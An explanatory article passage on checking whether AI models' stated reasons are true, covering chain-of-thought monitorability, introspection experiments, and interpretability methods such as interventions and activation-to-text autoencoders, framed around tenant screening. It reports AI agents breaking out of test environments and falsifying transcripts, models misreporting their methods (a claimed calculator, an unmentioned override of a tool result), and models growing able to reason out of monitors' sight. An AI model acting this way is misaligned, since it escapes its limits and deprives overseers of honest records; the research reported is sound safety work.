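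*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model that can act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the model's internal activity still predicted the decision no better than a baseline that used only text. At the end, it predicted the decision almost perfectly (AUROC 0.976). The paper warns that internal activity at that point may contain information copied from the finished explanation, so the final figure needs caution. But the earlier figures suggest that the decision was not fixed in advance. Whether a chain of thought comes before or after the real decision seems to vary, so a tester has to check each model and task.

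### Can models report their internal states?

After answering a question, a model could give the right reason for its answer without any information about its own processing. It could infer a likely reason from the question and the answer, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Wilson made the same argument about people. To test whether a model can do more than that, researchers need a fact about its internal state that does not appear in the conversation.

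Lindsey created such facts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by adding the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activity and recording how this changed the model's reports about itself. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), describes the procedure. The researchers tell the model that they will inject a "thought" about a particular word in half of the trials, then ask whether it detects one. To get full credit, the model must also name the word or a closely related concept. The trials without an injection identify models that always answer yes.

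Lindsey found that models could sometimes notice and identify the injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but the ability was "highly unreliable and context-dependent". *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested a different model. In its baseline test, an injection raised the probability that the model answered "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. Simply asking a model may therefore fail to reveal whatever ability it has.

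In another of Lindsey's experiments, some models could use their recall of earlier intentions to distinguish their own output from words that researchers had inserted into it. This is more relevant to after-the-fact reasons, because a model that cannot make this distinction might mistakenly defend an answer it never gave. But recognising its own answer is easier for a model than identifying what caused it, and none of these experiments shows that a model can identify which entry in an applicant's file led it to recommend refusal. A landlord can check the chatbot's stated reason by changing the entry it cites and asking for a new recommendation in a fresh conversation.

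### Visible reasoning in late 2026

The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when the model needed it to reach the answer, and models now need one for fewer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the institute's latest findings on whether people can follow what models are doing.

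One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the gap is large. A newer model may not need to write out its working on a problem where an earlier model did, so evidence that the earlier model's reasoning was necessary does not carry over. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical paper behind these findings, that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

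Newer models can also control their visible reasoning better. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Later that year, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that AISI had found greater control in Astra, according to The Stack, a technology news site. A model with this control can more easily leave a reason out, but the finding does not show how often models do so in ordinary use.

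In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models solve more problems without written reasoning when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes in design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text that other models produced. The researchers call these two abilities "imperfect proxies" for how much people can learn from a chain of thought, and neither directly measures how often the reasoning is false.

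Better text prediction is also one of developers' main goals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong forum post, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models that predict text better are consistently more able to work without written reasoning, and asks all leading AI companies to publish the relationship for their own models. If the pattern holds, ordinary progress will keep making written reasoning less necessary, even if nobody trains a model to hide anything.

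Developers may be able to counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a reader, in one case because training had compressed it, and all three improved. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain of thought and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

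Reasoning that predicts an answer well may still give the wrong cause, as the landlord's refusal letters did. A model could likewise earn much of this reward by giving a false reason that always accompanied the same decision. The hint test could help reveal whether it had done so, because the tester knows at least one of the real causes.

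## Can examining a model's internals verify an explanation?

Tests of explanation accuracy lack a reference to check explanations against, and a model's internals seem to provide one. When a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which feed into the answer. Whoever runs the model can save these numbers, change some of them and rerun the rest of the calculation.

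The record of a model's computation consists of numbers, and researchers have to work out what they mean. Anthropic and other developers call this work interpretability, although by NIST's definitions it is explainability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the aim is to explain both what information a model holds and how it transforms and combines information across its layers. The difference between holding information and using it would matter to a landlord who uses a chatbot to screen tenants, because an applicant's past eviction could show up in the model's activations without affecting its advice.

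### Finding a step and changing it

The best-known attempt to trace such steps in a commercial model is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its individual neurons are hard to read because most of them do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The method has four steps:

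1. Trace which features contributed to an answer, and to one another, in the replacement model.
2. Label the features by reading passages of text that activate them, and group related ones.
3. Predict how the answer would change if one group were weaker, stronger or replaced by another.
4. Make that change in the original model and see whether the prediction was right.

In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The tracing suggested that Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. If so, replacing the Texas features with California features should make the model name California's capital. When the researchers made that change, the model answered "Sacramento".

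A tester without access to the internals could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the question and get the same answer as the intervention produced. But that would not show whether the model had worked out the state or memorised an answer for each city. The intervention is evidence that it worked out the state, although Lindsey and colleagues found that it also used a shortcut.

Internal tests are also useful when a model bases its answer on something it inferred. In one example, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the question did not mention it. Suppressing them changed the model's top suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. If a screening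 model inferred an applicant's ethnicity from several details in a file, a tester could not remove that inference by deleting one entry, but might be able to suppress it inside the model.

### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

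They found that the model used a different method, running two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", which gave a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

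The researchers tested the addition-table feature on a different task, in which the model had to supply the year, 1995, in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The same feature was active because 36 ends in 6 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded, ends in 9. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

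The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but there was no sign of the carrying it described, so its explanation was partly right. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave plausible reasons that missed the real cause. A test based on predicting the model's output would not have caught the error, since anyone who believed the model used the school method would also have predicted 95.

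### What the tracing left out

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A lender that owes every refused applicant accurate reasons could not rely on a method with that success rate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that each graph took a great deal of human effort.

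Some of the gaps come from the replacement model, which does not reproduce the original's activations exactly. The researchers fill the difference with "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. They also do not trace how the model's attention mechanism selects which earlier words to use, and their graphs do not show why a feature stayed inactive.

These gaps affected a test of the model's written reasoning. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it gave a value of 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features involved made the model less likely to give 0.8. This evidence goes further than a hint test, which can show that a hint changed the answer but not how. The researchers still could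 not explain why the model used the user's answer, because that depended on attention.

When the user suggested no answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, but they could not rule out a calculation their tools had missed. The same caution applies to the missing carry in the addition example. Finding a step and confirming it with an intervention is much stronger evidence than failing to find one.

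### Recognising an unfamiliar name

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model avoids making up answers, which bears on NIST's knowledge limits principle. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name and said it could not find a definite record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "basketball".

The model appears to decline to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the model, acting as an assistant, receives a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress that group. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made the model express uncertainty.

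This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot answer the question. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. If a vendor says its model declines questions it cannot answer, the model may instead be declining questions about names it does not recognise. A buyer could check by asking for obscure facts about famous people.

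Some results did not fit the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### What an intervention proves

Suppose a landlord's chatbot recommends refusing an applicant and gives an eviction as the reason. A tester finds a feature that seems to represent evictions and suppresses it, and the chatbot then recommends accepting the applicant. This proves that something the tester changed affected the recommendation in this case. The test could also have counted against the explanation, since a false one would probably have led the tester to predict the wrong result.

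The test leaves several questions open. The feature may represent court records in general rather than evictions, if the passages used to label it did not distinguish between the two. Other features may have mattered as much. The result may not hold for other applicants. If the tester had to push the feature far beyond its normal range, this may have forced an outcome the feature does not ordinarily produce. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, making the model give synonyms instead of antonyms took six times the normal activation. Suppressing random features by the same amount would show whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

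An experiment's design can also guarantee part of the result. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so some effects on features before that layer automatically match their predictions. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. Šekrst and Geld agree that this makes the test more independent, because the output comes from the original model, although the features still belong to the replacement model.

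An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the model has two internal units, A and B, that both switch on when an applicant has an eviction, and the model refuses the applicant if either is on. Suppressing only A has no effect because B is still on, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the eviction did not matter.

### Several accounts can fit

The same example shows why there may be no single correct account of a model's internals. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a task, and researchers often judge one by how closely its output matches the whole model's. A circuit containing only A would reproduce every decision, and so would one containing only B.

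*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrates this problem at four levels. Several circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour without error, and one circuit can have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms can each predict the effect of every intervention, and a single algorithm can match several parts of the network equally well. Rival explanations can therefore all pass every internal test a company runs. The company could still learn something useful if all the explanations that pass agree on the point at issue, such as whether the eviction mattered.

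Researchers can also find convincing patterns where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard analyses, they found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including some based on interventions, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

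If each of 30 million features had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing to support an explanation by coincidence, about 30 would do so. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. A company could ask its vendor to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model. If the explanation looks equally convincing there, the original finding is weak evidence.

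### How well the methods do on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares these methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds the circuit for a task, by measuring how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. The tester changes the concept at that location and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

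Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, break activations down into features that people can often name, like the replacement model in Anthropic's study. In the second part of MIB, these features were no better than the raw neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which is supervised, meaning that researchers specify the concept to look for.

That is less of a drawback for someone checking an explanation than for someone exploring a model, because the explanation already names the concept. But a search for a location that responds as predicted may find only one of several that fit equally well. Later entries to the shared task improved on both parts of the benchmark, in one case by filtering out components with unstable effects. The benchmark lets researchers compare methods, but a high score on four tasks does not show that a method can check the reasons for a refused tenancy.

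### Translating activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs much less work from the reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, modified two copies of a language model. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description in English. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and report the fraction of variance explained:

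FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description was no more useful than the average. The method scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

It helped researchers diagnose a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

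In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would naturally have assumed that the answer came from the tool. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that instead. Tracing its features supported this account.

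The descriptions also contain many false details. The rate of false claims about the text the model was reading stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they were about broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring words. The researchers recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing those by other means.

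Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score does not measure accuracy. Suppose a description reads, "This concerns an eviction, and it is why the model will refuse." The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second half could be false and lower the score little or not at all, because rebuilding the activation requires identifying it but not knowing what it does. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a related problem. There is no ground truth about the underlying computation, so the paper calls descriptions "plausible" or "implausible" rather than true or false.

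Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions with interventions. In one experiment, the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the model was choosing even numbers because its instructions said they earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often.

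The researchers take the second result as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but point out that it might represent the instructions, or a leaning towards certain numbers, rather than a belief. Their objection is strongest in the cases where developers most want the method, such as when they suspect that a model privately recognises a safety test, because nobody can directly observe whether it does. The objection matters less when an explanation cites an eviction, because a tester can check that claim by deleting the eviction from the file.

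Researchers are also developing simpler ways to read activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. An earlier version averaged over many positions in the text, including some that added noise. The new version mostly discards those positions. They call the work preliminary.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

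In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved.

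Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Monitoring requires less reliability than verifying an explanation, because a monitor can be useful if it often flags something worth investigating, whereas the explanation in a refusal letter has to be correct for the individual applicant.

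### Who can run these tests

All these methods require access to a model's activations, and most companies that use a leading model through a vendor's service do not have it.

| Who | Usual access | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of a vendor's service | Inputs, outputs and perhaps some written reasoning | Whether changing an input changes the answer |
| An outside investigator | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Anything from transcripts to internals |
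| A user of an open model | The model's weights and activations | The effect of changing an internal step |
| The developer | Weights, activations and training data | The same, and where a behaviour came from |

Even investigators working at a developer's offices may not be able to examine a model's internals. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an inquiry into an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI but worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

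A company that wants internal evidence could run an open model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their tool for popular open models, which people can try on Neuronpedia's website (Neuronpedia, 2026). The company would still need specialist staff, and its findings would apply only to that model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether methods that work on open models also work on developers' unpublished designs, though some probably do.

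Otherwise, the company has to ask the vendor to run the tests or let an independent assessor run them. The contract could specify which explanations to check, how strong an intervention may be and which controls to include, such as random features. A fluent description of the model's "thoughts" would not be enough by itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

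Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that opacity is a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Tests of a model's internals could eventually help remove that barrier. A lender that cannot run them can still check many of the reasons given for a decision by changing the application and seeing whether the decision changes. But if a reason rests on something the model inferred, there may be no single entry to change.
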